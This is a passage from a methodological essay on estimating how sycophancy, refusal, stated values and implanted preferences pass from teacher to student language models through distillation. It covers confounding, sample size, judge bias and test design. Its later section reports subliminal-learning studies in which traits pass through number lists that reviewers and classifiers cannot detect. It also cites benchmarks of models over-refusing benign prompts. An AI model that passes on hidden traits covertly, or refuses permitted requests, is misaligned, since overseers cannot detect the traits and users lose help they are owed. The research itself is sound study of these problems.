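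The equivalent experiment is to train every student base model on every teacher. Here are the students' scores for two teachers and two base models, with a = 0 and, as before, b = 0.3 and c = 0.6. Teacher X comes from the same family as base X, and teacher Y comes from the same family as base Y.

| | Teacher X (40%) | Teacher Y (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base X (30%) | 30% | 24% |
| Base Y (10%) | 18% | 12% |

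If each teacher had trained only a student from its own family, we would see the students at 30% and 12%. Dividing that 18-point gap by the 20-point gap between the teachers would give a slope of 0.9. In the full cross, teacher X's students average 24% and teacher Y's average 18%, and this 6-point gap gives the correct slope of 0.3. Students built on different base models differ by 12 points on average, which is the effect of descent.

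A crossed design can also measure moderation, but it needs at least two teachers with different scores in each family to estimate a slope among related pairs. Using a high-refusal and a low-refusal version of each teacher would require eight students.

Saad Saoud also ran a full cross, with four parental lines in each parental role and 40 offspring for each of the 16 combinations. The identity of both parents had a significant effect on five of the six traits he measured. He doesn't call the result a heritability, partly because he built the four lines to be distinct rather than sampling them from a population.

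*The Double Pedigree* recommends moving the young as early as possible, before they learn from their original group. This may be impossible for language models, since a base model's pretraining data can already contain text written by the teacher or related models. Some teacher-student pairs are also hard to train, because matching probabilities token by token is straightforward only if both models have the same vocabulary, and unrelated models often don't.

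### Comparing students within a family

Researchers who can't train new models can still use data on many existing teacher-student pairs. They can give each student base model its own intercept, known as a family fixed effect, and estimate a common slope from differences within families. This tests whether, among students from the same base model, those with more sycophantic teachers are more sycophantic. It also removes anything the base model adds equally to all of its students, even if B doesn't capture it.

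Geneticists use the same method to exclude the effects of a common environment. *On estimation of genetic variance within families using genome-wide identity-by-descent sharing* notes that treating family effects as fixed avoids bias from that environment but discards potentially useful information about differences between families. The loss could be large for language models. A family with only one teacher-student pair contributes nothing to the estimate. If half the variance in teachers' scores lies between families, discarding it makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

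Deciding what counts as a family is also difficult. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, treats the 0.5-billion- and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 as separate families because each is available as its own base model. Yet both come from one developer and may well behave similarly. Putting them in one family would allow more comparisons, but the family's single intercept would then have to cover any differences between them. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the same problem in linguistics, where using one intercept per language family ignores the branches within it.

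Developers do not always declare a model's ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared model weights and found that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. An analysis that grouped models only by developer would have put the two in different families.

### Using a matrix of relatedness

The "animal model" of quantitative genetics uses the degree of relatedness between individuals. Wilson, Réale and colleagues, in *An ecologist's guide to the animal model*, describe it as a type of mixed-effects model for populations in which we know how individuals are related. Each animal has an unobserved genetic contribution to its trait, and a relationship matrix sets the correlation between relatives' contributions, with entries of 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings.

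A version for distillation could be

S = a + bT + u + e,

where u is the contribution of the student's ancestry. For students i and j, the covariance of u is K_ij·V_u. K_ij would be 1 for students with the same base model, 0 for students with unrelated base models, and something in between for students whose base models are cousins. The model uses every pair in the data but gives more weight to comparisons between close relatives when ancestry matters a lot. Nobody appears to have used it yet to study behavioral traits in language models.

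The usual way of fitting this model assumes that u is unrelated to T, which is false when ancestry is a confounder. Giving close relatives extra weight reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Adding each family's average teacher score as a predictor would help, because the coefficient on T would then reflect differences within families.

Kruuk and Hadfield (2007), in *How to separate genetic and environmental causes of similarity between relatives*, tested the animal model on simulated and wild populations. The model reduced the bias from shared environments, especially when the pedigree covered several generations and few animals arrived from outside. When the effect of the common environment was strong, the model worked best combined with cross-fostering. Language models seem poorly suited to this method because their known pedigrees are often short and newly pretrained models keep arriving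 with no recorded ancestors.

The animal model's added complexity doesn't always change the answer. *Estimating Heritabilities and Genetic Correlations* (Åkesson, Bensch and colleagues, 2008) applied both parent-offspring regression and the animal model to the same great reed warblers. The heritability estimates for wing length were 0.76 and 0.72 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.1. However, the study found no significant effect of a shared mother or nest on any of the eight traits, so there was probably little confounding to remove.

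The relatedness matrix is the hardest part to obtain. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) inferred a family tree for 111 open and 45 closed models from the similarity of their outputs, and the tree reproduced known relationships reasonably well. But distillation makes a student's outputs more like its teacher's, so some of the transfer would appear as shared ancestry in a matrix built from outputs. Adjusting for that matrix would then remove part of the effect under study.

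Output-based methods also make many mistakes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigned each of 163 models to the family of the model with the most similar outputs. These assignments were correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

Weights seem to be a better guide to descent, because a student's weights start from those of its own base model, whichever model teaches it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that the farther apart two models are on the family tree, the more their weights tend to differ. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared the base version of LLaMA-2-7B with three known derivatives and seven independently trained models of the same architecture. The derivatives scored between 0.336 and 0.996 on the paper's measure of relatedness, while the independent models all scored within 0.00005 of zero.

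Developers of closed models don't publish the weights, though, and comparing weights can't detect every kind of shared background. If a developer trains two models from scratch on mostly the same text, their weights may look unrelated even though the models behave similarly. A matrix that combines weights with records of the developer and training data might do better, but someone would have to decide how much each source should count.

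### How many pairs a study needs

Even an unconfounded slope may be too imprecise to be useful. For n independent pairs, the standard error of the slope is approximately

(residual standard deviation) / (teachers' standard deviation × √(n − 1)).

Suppose students' scores typically fall 8 points from the regression line and teachers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the slope is then 0.21 with 15 pairs and 0.10 with 60. If the estimated slope is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.76 with 15 pairs, so it includes both no transfer and very strong transfer. With 60 pairs, it runs from 0.09 to 0.51. A study would need about 60 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true slope of 0.3 at the 5% significance level.

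Adjusting for the base model raises these numbers if B and T are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 15% larger, and keeping the same chance of detection takes nearly 80 pairs. Using a wider range of teachers is often an easier way to gain precision than adding pairs. With a standard deviation of 20 points among teachers, 15 pairs are about as informative as 60 were before, provided the relationship stays linear over the wider range.

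These calculations treat every pair as independent, which is wrong when pairs share a teacher. Two equally sycophantic teachers might phrase concessions differently, and one teacher's style might be easier for students to pick up. All of that teacher's students would then score above the line. Training more students from that teacher would measure its influence more precisely, but would reveal little about how other teachers' students behave.

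Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also discusses it. If each teacher has m students whose residuals have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + ρ(m − 1). Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose 60 students come from 15 teachers with four students each, and ρ = 0.5. The design effect is then 2.5, so the effective sample size is 24 and the standard error is about 0.17 instead of 0.10. At ρ = 1, the effective sample size would be 15, the number of teachers.

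Pairs from the same family are partly redundant for the same reason. They are usually less redundant than pairs that share a teacher, because teachers within a family can still differ. Åkesson and colleagues averaged full siblings before fitting the regression, so that a large brood did not count as many separate observations. Researchers could similarly average a teacher's students, at least when the students have the same base model.

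Statisticians can instead use standard errors that account for clusters of related observations, but the usual methods need many clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate actually has a rate of 8% to 12%. Estimates of how much models vary are also unreliable in small samples. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and calls its estimates of the variance between them only indicative. A distillation study with six teachers would have the same problem, even if it trained a hundred students.

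## Errors from the way traits are tested

The slope can be wrong even when there are enough teacher-student pairs to make it precise. Testers can't directly observe a model's true tendency to give in to users or refuse requests, so they infer it from responses to a limited set of prompts, in one response format, which another model usually judges. Random errors in the teachers' scores pull the slope toward zero. Errors that a teacher and its student share push it up, even when the student has inherited nothing.

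### How errors enter the slope

Let T and S stand for the true scores, meaning the rates a tester would find with an unlimited supply of suitable prompts. The measured scores are T + u for the teacher and S + v for the student, where u and v are errors unrelated to the true scores. Suppose that shared ancestry plays no part, so S = a + bT + e. The covariance between the measured scores is then b·Var(T) + Cov(u,v), and the variance of the teachers' measured scores is Var(T) + Var(u). Dividing one by the other gives

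measured slope = [b·Var(T) + Cov(u,v)] / [Var(T) + Var(u)].

Random error in the students' scores, with variance v, scatters the points more widely around the line and widens the confidence interval, but it doesn't bias the slope.

Suppose b = 0.3 and Var(T) = 100. On a 100-item test, the score of a model that shows the behavior about half the time has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which adds a variance of 25. Suppose also that the test itself adds a second error, again with a variance of 25, that affects a teacher and its student equally.

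| Situation | Calculation | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 30/100 | 0.30 |
| Random error from a 100-item test | 30/(100 + 25) | 0.24 |
| Random error plus shared test error | (30 + 25)/(100 + 25 + 25) | 0.37 |
| The same two errors, but no inheritance (b = 0) | 25/(100 + 25 + 25) | 0.17 |

A longer test reduces only the random error. With 1,000 items, the random variance falls to 2.5 and the slope in the second row rises to 0.29, close to the true value. But the slope in the third row rises to 0.43, further from the true value, and the slope in the last row rises to 0.20.

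An error that is the same for every model does not change the slope. If a judge adds five points to every score, only the intercept changes. The harmful errors differ from one teacher to the next but are similar within each teacher-student pair.

### Where shared errors come from

The simplest source of error is testing the teacher and student on the same prompts. Suppose one model family refuses requests that mention locks, and the refusal test includes many questions about locks. A teacher and a student from that family would both score above their general refusal rates, and running the same prompts again would not reveal the problem. The system prompt also affects the results, since some traits disappear when the tester removes it.

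Scoring teachers and students with the same judge can have a similar effect. A judge that mistakes long, hedged answers for refusals will overstate refusal in teachers that hedge and in students that learned to hedge from them. An inherited writing style would then be counted as an inherited tendency to refuse.

The problem may be worse if the judge is related to the models it scores. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favor students trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average bias score was 19.3% when the model that wrote the data was derived from the judge and used the same instructions, 8.9% when the two models came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family. These scores measure a general preference for related students, not how far a sycophancy or refusal score would shift. Still, a distillation study that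 used the teacher as the judge would come close to the case with the highest bias score.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models with two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. The Llama judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers at 0.11%, and the Qwen judge put it at 1.12%. The Llama judge could be lenient toward models from its own family, or the Qwen judge could be stricter with every model. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the two judges' ratings of Qwen models.

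Finally, teacher and student may share a habit tied to the response format. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a teacher's preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passes to students through data that never refers to it. The preference passed to students in 7 of 8 models, with shifts toward the preferred letter ranging from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens (the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens) cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, which was within noise.

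On a value questionnaire, an inherited preference for one answer letter could easily look like inherited values. Suppose that "A" always means "agree" on a questionnaire about traditional values. A teacher that prefers "A" chooses it 20 percentage points more often than its unmodified version does, and its student chooses it 5 percentage points more often than a matched control student. The transfer ratio for traditional values would appear to be 5/20 = 0.25, although neither model's values had changed. If "A" meant "disagree" on half the questions, the letter preference would raise the score on one half and lower it on the other, and the two shifts would roughly cancel.

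The effect of answer position depends on the model and the language. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that in English, Qwen3-30B-MoE performed almost equally well wherever the right answer was placed, but its performance fluctuated noticeably in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4's performance was nearly uniform even when it didn't reason before answering. Questions about values may be more affected because they have no right answer to outweigh a model's preference for a particular answer letter.

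### What sycophancy tests measure

Different sycophancy tests can show opposite changes in the same model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* gave three tests to the same models at successive stages of training. The first counts switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. The second counts agreement with opinions the user has stated, and the third counts flattering or evasive responses to people describing personal problems. The table gives each score in percent, first for the model right after pretraining and then for the finished model.

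| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Agrees with an opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

In all three models, the first score fell while the other two rose. The testing may explain part of this difference, because freshly pretrained models needed a different prompt format and often gave incoherent answers, which the researchers filtered out. But the results also conflict at later stages, where this problem is smaller. Between supervised fine-tuning and the finished model, Tülu 3's sycophancy fell by 5.2 points on the first test and rose by 8.7 points on the second.

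Rankings of models can disagree just as badly. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, whereas ELEPHANT, the source of the third test above, ranks Gemini as the least. The gap in *SycEval* is small, with Gemini at 62.47% and the lowest-scoring model, ChatGPT, at 56.71%. SycEval also counts changes from a wrong answer to the right one as sycophancy, and these made up three-quarters of the total. A student that inherited a willingness to accept valid corrections would score as more sycophantic on such a test.

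Syco-bench has four tests, including whether the model sides with the user over a friend in an argument and whether it plays along with delusions. It describes the relationships between the tests as generally weak, and *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3. Averaging the tests wouldn't help much. Even if every correlation were 0.3, the average of the four tests would have a reliability of only 0.63 as a measure of one general trait, which would shrink a slope of 0.3 to 0.19.

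Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Most accepted that deferring to a user's claims counts as sycophancy, but they were divided over softened feedback and a reassuring tone. A study of inheritance therefore needs to report a separate slope for each behavior, since the slope for abandoning correct answers can't be used to estimate the slope for flattery.

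The result of even a single test depends heavily on its wording. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that some of SycEval's scripted objections name an alternative answer ("I think the answer is B") while others only express doubt. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted the user's position by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points.

The position of the instruction about reply format also affected the results. On 36 questions that both models answered correctly without pressure, putting a "letter only" instruction in the question instead of in the objection made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The wording of the instruction also differed slightly between the two positions. Shifts in opposite directions are more troubling than a shift in the same direction across models, because they change the differences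 between models, which determine the slope. If a teacher and a student from the same family react to such a detail in the same way, their scores will share an error.

Confidence intervals for a benchmark score usually leave out the effect of prompt wording. *SyPS* (2026) reports a sycophancy rate of 50.3% for Llama-3.2-3B, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 51.8%. That interval reflects the choice of test items, and the paper uses a separate score for sensitivity to the prompt. Averaging over many phrasings, as Blank and colleagues did with their 11 objections, is a partial remedy.

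*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) argues that apparent sycophancy in some tests may result from several other biases acting together, and that medical tests assume the model knew enough to resist. The paper instead presents a factual question as a bet between two people, one of whom may be the user. For open-ended conversations, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a questionnaire that human raters helped to refine. Three language models used it to distinguish chatbots that researchers had made more or less sycophantic. But each model rated every conversation only once, so it is unclear how consistent the ratings are. Chatbots built to differ are also probably easier to tell apart than ordinary teachers.

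### What refusal tests measure

The simplest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", but this can count helpful replies as refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then offers medical advice. Keyword matching also misses refusals worded differently, and Al Hasan and Biswas note that it can't reliably classify partial refusals or answers that open with a safety warning. Both studies therefore used language models as judges, and *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used one trained for the task.

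Missing some refusals can bias the slope if the share missed differs between models. If a keyword list catches 60% of every model's refusals, both scores shrink in proportion and the slope stays the same. If it catches 90% of the teachers' refusals but only 50% of the students', a slope of 0.3 becomes 0.17. If the share it catches depends on the phrases the teacher uses most, and the student has copied them, the teacher's and student's scores share an error. This seems especially likely when students train on the teacher's text.

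"Refusal" also covers at least two behaviors, refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and the evidence conflicts on how closely they are related. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) across their models between refusing benign prompts and producing harmful answers. One model, Airavata-7B, refused 40.7% of the benign prompts on one benchmark, yet gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. By contrast, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and their refusals of benign borderline questions. Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98–99% but answered only 78–84% of the benign questions.

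The two studies measure slightly different things. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content, and a model can respond safely to a toxic prompt without refusing it. Their two judges also disagreed about which answers were harmful. Across models and benchmarks, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-answer rates correlated at only 0.36. Scores that noisy would reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.5. That is still far from zero, so disagreement between the judges can't fully explain the difference from *SSP-Bench*.

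It is unclear which judge was better. One of the researchers checked 50 responses reported as disagreements between the judges, and sided with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges disagreed on all 50, the counts can't both be right, because each human label could match only one judge.

Tests of over-refusal can also give conflicting results. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of benign prompts on one benchmark, OR-Bench, but only 1.6% on another, XSTest. *SSP-Bench* found a weak negative relationship between XSTest and its own test. Tests sometimes agree weakly only because the models are too similar. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that measures of refusal and harmfulness during training agreed closely only when the training data made the model's behavior vary enough. Researchers should check two refusal tests on teachers that refuse at widely different rates before concluding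 that the tests measure different traits.

### What questionnaires about values measure

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, asked models 206 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is in life. They recorded answers in three ways, using the probability of the answer letter, the probability of the whole answer, and the model's generated text. They then changed details that should not matter, by starting the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", reversing the order of the answers, or replacing the letters with numbers.

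The answers often changed under all three methods. Larger models gave more stable answers, and the probability of the whole answer was the most stable measure on average. Averaging over several prompts did not remove the effect of the order and labels of the options, so a study needs to vary both. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives each questionnaire with the response options in both orders.

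Another approach is to make the model choose between two outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes work by Mazeika and colleagues that used such forced choices and found coherent preferences, which persisted across seven languages and changes in phrasing and option labels. This coherence makes forced choice a good candidate for comparing teachers with students. However, the preferences may differ in deployment, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* examines how the deployment context reshapes them.

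High consistency can also be misleading because a model's stable answers may be the same ones other models give. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rate how socially desirable 100 personality statements are, 30 times each. Ratings from any two runs of the same model correlated at about 0.98, but the two models' average ratings correlated at 0.99, although the models come from different developers. A teacher and a student that give nearly identical answers to such a questionnaire may therefore only be agreeing on what nearly every model would say. Evidence of inheritance has to come from differences between teachers.

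A model's stated values may also be only weakly related to its conduct. Shen and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a value should guide a decision, such as whether to take in elderly parents or find them a care home. They asked models to rate each option and compared the ratings with the models' stated values. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and the highest was about 0.4. Because these ratings are also statements, the link between stated values and what a model does when it acts on a user's behalf could be even weaker. A steep slope on a value questionnaire is evidence that students inherit their teachers' answers, but finding out whether they also inherit the conduct requires a separate test.

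### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

A percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so a test that is too easy or too hard hides differences between models. In the tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, about half the models gave no harmful answers on XSTest. If all the students were at that floor, regressing their XSTest scores on their teachers' would give a slope near zero, even if some students had inherited a tendency that harder prompts would expose. SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, which left little room for a teacher to raise that rate.

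The way a tester samples answers can create a floor as well. With greedy decoding, the model always produces its most likely next token. Gupta and colleagues note that a model that gives in on 20% of random draws would usually score 0% under greedy decoding, because its most likely response is still to hold firm. If a student's rate on such a question rose from 20% to 40%, the test would record no change. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing 20 responses to each question. Some effects would not show up in any behavioral test, though. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found that Phi-3-medium had a clear internal representation of the letter preference that did not affect its choices.

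Researchers can address floors and ceilings by analyzing log-odds instead of percentages. If p is the rate of a behavior, its log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)], which have no upper or lower limit. The choice of scale can change the slope a great deal. For example, if training leaves every student's log-odds exactly 3 below its teacher's, the slope on the log-odds scale is 1.

| Teacher's rate | Teacher's log-odds | Student's log-odds | Student's rate |
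|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | −5.2 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 2.2 | −0.8 | 30.9% |

In percentage points, the slope is 0.10 between the first two teachers and 0.65 between the last two. One simple rule explains all three students, but someone who looked only at percentages might conclude that sycophantic teachers pass on their habits more completely.

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual fix is to add half a response to both the count of responses that show the behavior and the count of those that don't, but this makes the result depend on the length of the test. A model that never shows the behavior would score −5.3 on 100 items and −7.6 on 1,000. Fitting a logistic regression to the counts avoids this problem. The Price equation holds on either scale, but its terms describe the change in the average rate of a behavior only if the scores are percentages. To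 measure that change, a study should report the slope in percentage points and then check whether log-odds give a straighter line.

### Separate tests, repeated tests and corrections

The most direct way to remove a shared error is to test teachers and students differently, with separate prompts, another response format and a judge from an unrelated family. In the earlier example, Cov(u,v) would become zero and the measured slope would be 30/150 = 0.20. This is too low, but statistical methods can correct the remaining error.

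Correction for attenuation divides the measured slope by the reliability of the teachers' scores, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between models. Here the reliability is 100/150, or 0.67, so the corrected slope is 0.20/0.67 = 0.30, the true value.

The correction works only if the reliability is estimated properly. The easiest method is to run the same test twice and correlate the two sets of scores, but this treats any repeatable error as a real difference. If teachers and students take the same test and only the random error changes between runs, the correlation is 125/150 = 0.83. Correcting the slope of 0.37 would then raise it to 0.44, even farther from the true value of 0.30. With no inheritance, the correction would raise the slope from 0.17 to 0.20.

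Rerunning a test can also miss error from the choice of questions. A model that always answers each question the same way gets the same score in both runs, but its score could easily change by 5 points with a new set of 100 questions. Repeated testing should therefore use new questions as well as new samples of the model's answers.

A better design gives every teacher two tests, A and B, that have as little as possible in common, and gives the students test A. The slope is then

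b = Cov(student on A, teacher on B) / Cov(teacher on A, teacher on B).

In the example this is 30/100 = 0.3, and the calculation needs no separate estimate of reliability. A wider spread of scores on test B than on test A doesn't affect the result, because the difference in scale cancels. But the method requires both tests to measure the same trait. With two sycophancy tests as weakly related as those in Syco-bench, the denominator would be small and the estimate would vary widely from one sample of teachers to another.

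Correcting a slope by dividing it by a reliability of 0.8 also makes its standard error 25% larger. Researchers cannot assume that a reliability from another study applies to theirs, because reliability depends on how much the teachers vary. If the standard deviation of the teachers' true scores were 5 points instead of 10, the reliability of the same 100-item test would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

Errors in the base model's score, B, also bias the slope. In the last section's example of confounding, adjusting for B reduced the slope from 0.6 to the correct 0.3. If B has the same variance as T and comes from a 100-item test, the adjustment is incomplete and the slope is about 0.38, even if the teachers' and students' scores are measured without error.

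Subtracting a matched control student's score removes some shared errors without further correction, such as a preference for one answer letter that both students get from the base model. It does not remove random error or errors introduced with the trait, such as a new style of apology that causes the judge to score answers wrongly. With 100 items per model, the gap between a teacher and its unmodified version has a standard error of about 7 points, which is large if the gap is only 20 points. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 2 points.

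Judges need to be checked against human labels on responses from both teachers and students. Gupta and colleagues had four annotators label 48 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the majority of annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 compared to 0.63 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For a study of inheritance, the human-labeled sample should be large enough to compare the judge's error rates across teachers, and between each teacher and its students.

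## Experiments that implant a preference in the teacher

Researchers can rule out confounding by ancestry by taking two copies of one model, giving one a new preference, and having each teach another copy of the original model. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly with favorite animals. Their students usually train on lists of numbers, which seem unrelated to animals. Researchers call transfer through such data subliminal learning.

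### The number-sequence experiment

The design comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made a teacher by giving a chat model a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) that said it loved owls. They then had the teacher continue short lists of numbers. A typical request gave five numbers and asked for up to ten more, in a fixed format with no other text. A filter discarded any reply that contained anything else. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists.

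The researchers compared this student with the original model and with a matched control student. Across many differently worded questions about its favorite animal, the owl student chose owls substantially more often than either of them. The result held for other animals and trees. Traits also passed to students through code and worked math problems. Reading the data did not reliably reveal the teacher's trait, and neither did asking language models to classify it.

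With a control student, we can express such a result as a transfer ratio, which is the student's shift divided by the teacher's. A teacher instructed to love owls presumably names them nearly every time. If the unmodified model hardly ever does, the teacher's shift is close to 100 percentage points, and a student that names owls 60 points more often than its control has a ratio of about 0.6. This ratio is the slope between two extreme teachers, so we can't infer from it whether a teacher halfway between them would produce a student halfway between their students.

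### Pairs with the same or different base models

Cloud and colleagues also trained students whose base model differed from the teacher's. A GPT-4.1 nano student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher picked up the teacher's preference, but a Qwen2.5 student did not. The preference also failed to transfer between most pairs of different GPT models. It did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The researchers ran each pairing at least five times, with a different animal each time, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to rule out a slope as small as 0.05.

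A theorem in the same work helps explain the pattern. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change slightly. If the student takes one sufficiently small training step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, its weights move toward the teacher's, whatever inputs it trains on. This is easiest to see if the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, so a training step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

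Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for those inputs. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between them is no longer small and the argument fails.

The theorem concerns the direction of one training step, so it can't be used to predict how strong the student's preference will be after thousands of steps. It also fits some forms of distillation better than others. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that transfer is unsurprising when the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities, but much harder to explain when it is trained only on sampled tokens.

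The 2025 version states that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. The version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), says the base models can be the same "or behaviourally matched". Even this condition now looks too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models that differ in known ways and checked how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

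| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Runs in which the student beat every control |
|---|---|
| Same model | 97% |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% |

These percentages measure how often transfer was detectable across many training settings, so they aren't slopes. Some successful runs between different models also lasted long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Still, a shared base clearly made transfer more common, and successful runs typically had larger effects when the teacher and student were the same model.

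The advantage may be specific to learning from sampled text. When Tang and colleagues switched to on-policy distillation, preferences passed between different models with no consistent advantage for identical ones. This method gives the student more direct information about the teacher's preference, because the teacher's probabilities guide the training and include those for animal names even where no animal appears in the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison between the teacher's and student's probabilities greatly reduced transfer.

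### Successes and failures in open models

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* repeated the experiment with ten animals and added actors and politicians. Each teacher produced 30,000 replies, and 10,000 of those that passed the filter became training data. The researchers then asked every student 50 questions, 100 times each.

One of the largest effects was in Qwen2.5-7B, where a control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. If the teacher always named him, the transfer ratio would be about 0.78. But Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did, which makes the ratio negative. Effects were generally smaller in Gemma3-4B, and Ministral-8B showed almost none for any kind of trait.

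Some of these results may have simple explanations. In the animal condition, only about half of the Qwen students' answers were valid, compared with 99% for the controls. The rest neither clearly answered nor clearly declined. A student that often fails to name any animal can name its teacher's favorite less often even if it has come to prefer that animal to others. Qwen also declined 20–25% of questions about politicians before the trait training and fewer afterward, so part of the rise for politicians comes from answering more questions. All three models were trained with the same settings, and Ministral might have shown an effect with a different learning rate.

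Politicians showed significantly larger effects than animals, but the study measured effects in log-odds, which can rise very far for a name that the control student almost never gives. The study's confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they come from five training runs on the same set of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that generating a new set from the same teacher changed the result much more than repeating the training did. Estimating the slope therefore requires several data sets per teacher.

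The replication also varied the data. Number lists transferred preferences better than chess moves did. The effect grew as the numbers went from three digits to one, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to carry less of the preference.

### How the amount of data changes the slope

The clearest results on the effect of the amount of data come from *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study used 16 animals and 16 plants as targets. For each target and each amount of data, it trained one student on the teacher's numbers and a matched control student. The researchers subtracted the control's score from the student's for the target and for every other animal or plant on a fixed list, then counted how often the target had the highest adjusted score.

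The target animal ranked first for only 2 of the 16 teachers with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. For plants, the count rose from 2 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000.

A teacher's preference may have transferred even when the student's favorite was a different animal. With little data, a teacher that loved tigers could produce a student that favored lions, and one that loved dolphins could produce a student that preferred whales. Similarly, when breeders select for one trait, a related trait also changes. A study that regressed only the students' tiger scores on the teachers' tiger scores would miss this shift. The shift might also explain why the replication, which used 10,000 examples, got a negative result for tigers.

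Larger data sets usually mean longer training, so Dong and colleagues checked whether the extra training was responsible. They showed every student about 300,000 examples, counting repeats. Some students saw 10,000 different lists about 30 times each, and others saw 60,000 lists about five times each. The first group scored 2.0 for the hidden preference and the second scored 7.4, although both had improved by similar amounts at continuing the numbers. The difference therefore came from how many different examples the teacher had supplied.

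How strongly a preference transfers also depends on the teacher's other preferences. When the researchers gave one teacher both a favorite animal and a favorite plant, the preference that came later in its instructions transferred more weakly until the data set was large.

### The same data with a different recipe

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common alternative that needs less computing power, freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can act.

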